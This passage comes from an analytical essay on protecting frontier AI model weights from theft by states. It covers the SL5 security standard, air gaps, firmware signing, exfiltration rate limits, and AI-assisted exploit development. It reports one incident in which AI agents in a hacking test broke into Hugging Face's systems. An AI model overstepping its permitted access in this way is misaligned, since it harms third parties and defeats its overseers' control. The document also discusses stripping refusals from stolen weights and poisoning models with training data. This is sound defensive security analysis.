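Anthropic aims to complete a major hardening of its internal systems by July 2027. It thinks its AI could plausibly automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but these dates mean its most valuable models could exist some months before the hardening is complete.

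OpenAI has published less about theft. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes protections against misuse of GPT-6 Astra and against unauthorised actions by the model, but does not discuss theft. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was working on the encryption that protects Astra's weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to use them, so encryption may not stop an attacker who controls the machines that run the model.

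An incident in 2026 gives some independent evidence about OpenAI's research systems. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and then checked each kind of work separately. The test system was far from air-gapped, since agents could reach another company's servers from it, but this doesn't show that the weights could have left by the same route.

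Neither company claims in these documents that it could stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Whether cheaper methods would be enough today

On this evidence, a state could probably steal weights today without its best tools. The known thefts from AI companies, such as the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, did not require advanced tools. Even Trenchant, whose business depended on keeping exploits secret, could not stop Peter Williams from copying some to a portable drive. A state that can recruit a similar insider, or find an unpatched server, can save its zero-days for targets without these weaknesses.

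But this holds only while simpler methods work. RAND's estimates describe an average technology company, and frontier companies are probably better protected and are spending more on security. Once they have patched their servers, restricted access to the weights and trained their staff to recognise deception, a state that still wants the weights will need better methods. A patch closes a software flaw for good, but employees remain open to bribery, and RAND's experts thought OC5 operations would succeed with bribery, extortion or planted recruits more than 80 per cent of the time. The state's best alternative to a top-tier tool may therefore be an insider, and p will stay low as long as insiders are easy to recruit or plant.

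### What it would take to reach SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what stopping OC5 operations might require. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The contributors they thank include security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, though this does not mean that those people endorse all of it. The document is a first draft and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare:

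- The company trains its most sensitive models, and uses them internally, on a network with no outside connections.
- Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each at a single site. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody can write and run code interactively.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers travel on encrypted drives.
- The AI chips protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them.
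- Nobody brings a phone or any other wireless device into the secure areas, which have shielding against radio signals and at least two authorised people present at all times.
- Two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and the company vets its staff more deeply the more access they have.

No company could simply buy all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend partly on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and Nvidia does not claim its security features withstand physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes special hardware for it. RAND recommended something similar in 2024.

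Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They leave open whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state, which matters to companies that train one model across several data centres.

The isolated network also can't serve the public, because a company that sells access to a model has to connect it to the internet. RAND said in 2024 that doing this at SL5 would need more research, so models on sale will probably have weaker protection than unreleased ones. If The Cipher Brief is right that unreleased models are the most valuable to steal, a company could still protect its most valuable models by keeping them on the isolated network until release.

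### The defences against the methods in the five cases

Stuxnet showed that code can cross an air gap if people carry files across it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate staging area until the company has screened it. But an AI company has to bring in enormous amounts of training data, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model. Stuxnet's developers only had to get their code in, whereas a thief would also have to get the weights out. The Equation Group's worm Fanny could carry information out of isolated networks, but only about a megabyte on each USB stick, so a terabyte would take about a million trips.

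The Equation Group's hard drive module worked because drives accepted altered firmware. Under the SL5 Standard, AI chips would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and they could prove to another machine which version they had booted. That would make a similar attack much harder. But an attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key could still sign altered firmware, much as Stuxnet used stolen certificates.

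The iPhone attacks are the easiest of the five to imagine against an AI company's staff. RAND cites Operation Triangulation as evidence that even companies strongly committed to security have such weaknesses. The ban on wireless devices would stop a hacked phone from recording conversations in the secure areas, but it would not protect what staff say or type elsewhere, which could include research methods. Governments can also rent this kind of tool, so a state without top-tier developers could use one on an AI company's staff at little risk to itself.

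Operation Triangulation used hidden registers to get past the iPhone's Page Protection Layer. The SL5 Standard relies on a similar barrier in AI chips, which should keep an attacker who controls the rest of the computer out of the chips' memory. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies test a sample of chips to confirm that these protections work as specified. The iPhones would probably have passed such a test, because nothing Apple had published mentioned the registers.

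### Why the size of the file matters

Weights differ from the things attackers stole in the known cases in one important way, which is their size. A password or a message takes up a few kilobytes at most. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The time needed to copy it is

t = N × b ÷ r,

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes for each and r is the rate at which data leaves. At 1 megabyte a second, t is 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or a million seconds, which is about 12 days.

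| Outgoing rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days |
| 96 kilobytes a second | 4 months |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years |

Twelve days is a short time for an attacker who can stay hidden for years, as Triangulation's operators did. But Kaspersky noticed that operation from unusual traffic that included downloads of only a few kilobytes. A terabyte is about a hundred million times the size of ten kilobytes, so a company that watches its outgoing traffic has a much better chance of noticing a transfer that large.

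A hardware limit on outgoing traffic works even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure for the limit, but one can be estimated from how long the weights stay valuable. If open models catch up in about four months, as Epoch AI estimated, a limit of 96 kilobytes a second would make a complete copy out of date by the time it arrived. For a restricted model that open models take a year to match, the limit would have to be about 32 kilobytes a second. If the thief could use only a tenth of the permitted traffic without raising suspicion, either copy would take ten times as long.

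Whether a company could work under such a limit depends on how much text its model has to send out. If a token takes up about four bytes, 96 kilobytes a second allows roughly 2 billion tokens a day, which might be enough for some internal research. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 terabytes, four times the size of the weights, so any limit that allowed ordinary business would also allow theft. This may be partly why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about the idea. Some called it incredibly useful and said it would barely affect legitimate work, while others said it would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. They suggest reducing that output, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they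 leave the enclave.

A traffic limit does not stop a person from walking out with a drive, which is how Williams took Trenchant's exploits. The searches, the two-person rules and the vetting are therefore as important to the defence as the limit. If they all worked, a thief would have to defeat the hardware that enforces the limit. That would take detailed knowledge of unusual equipment, and most of the five cases depended on the same kind of scarce knowledge.

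### Whether AI makes top-tier tools cheaper

OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that AI can now do much of the work of building an exploit chain. OpenAI reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. When OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

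These are some of the steps attackers need to infect a phone. But OpenAI ran the tests on its own product and did not name the browser or operating system its experts used. It did not publish what the exploits cost to produce, how reliably they worked or whether a defender would have noticed them. The browser attack also required someone to open a file, so it was not zero-click.

If AI does make exploits cheaper, both C and L in the spending rule fall, because the state spends less on developing the tool and can replace a lost exploit more easily. If C fell from $20 million to $2 million in the first example, and L from $60 million to $20 million, the right-hand side would be 2 + 0.5 × 20, or $12 million, and V would have to exceed only $40 million instead of $167 million. States could then justify using such tools on less valuable targets, including models that open models will soon match.

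Criminals would benefit too. RAND's experts gave OC3 operations only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of having zero-days at scale, and cheap AI could raise that considerably. A company at SL3 would then be less secure even if its defences stayed the same, and the use of zero-days would be weaker evidence of a top-tier attacker.

AI also helps defenders, who can search their own software for flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI is reporting the two V8 flaws to the developers and plans to give defenders wider access to Astra's advanced abilities. AI companies have an advantage because they can use a new model on their own systems before anyone else has it. It is too early to tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more. AI is less help with the knowledge that was scarce in most of the cases, because although a model can study a chip or a program faster than a person can, somebody still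 has to get hold of the equipment or the documents.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A state that stole the weights could remove those refusals and use the model to look for new zero-days. These could replace some of the exploits used in the theft, which makes L smaller for this target than for most others.
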